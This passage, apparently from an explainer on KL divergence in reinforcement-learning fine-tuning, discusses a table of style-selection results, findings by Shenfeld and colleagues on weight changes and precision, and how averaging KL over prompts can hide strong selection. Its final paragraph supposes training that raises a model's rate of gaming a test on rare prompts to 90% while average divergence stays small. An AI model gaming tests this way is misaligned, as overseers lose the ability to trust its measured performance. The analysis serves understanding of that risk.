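| Starting policy | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0 |
| Closest policy that is always right | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.39 nats |
| After fine-tuning on style B only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 nats |

Both trained policies went from 25% correct to 100%, so selection for correctness is as strong as it can be. The extra 1.61 nats in the last row come from selecting for a style the task didn't require.

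The earlier finding that PPO moves much further than best-of-n for the same gain in score is compatible with this result. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and their proof covers an ideal process with an exact reward, whereas real runs can drift in ways that don't affect the reward. They also acknowledge testing only moderately sized models.

How much the weights change is another separate quantity. Some researchers have reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that in their runs this happened because low-precision arithmetic rounded away many tiny changes. With 32-bit precision, no weights stayed unchanged, and performance was the same.

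KL divergence can also hide strong selection because it is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gives the model a chance to game a test, and training raises the rate of gaming on those prompts from 0.1% to 90%. The divergence on those prompts is at least 5.9 nats, but the average over all prompts can be as low as 0.006 nats if nothing else changes. By comparison, best-of-2 sampling moves a policy by up to 0.19 nats.
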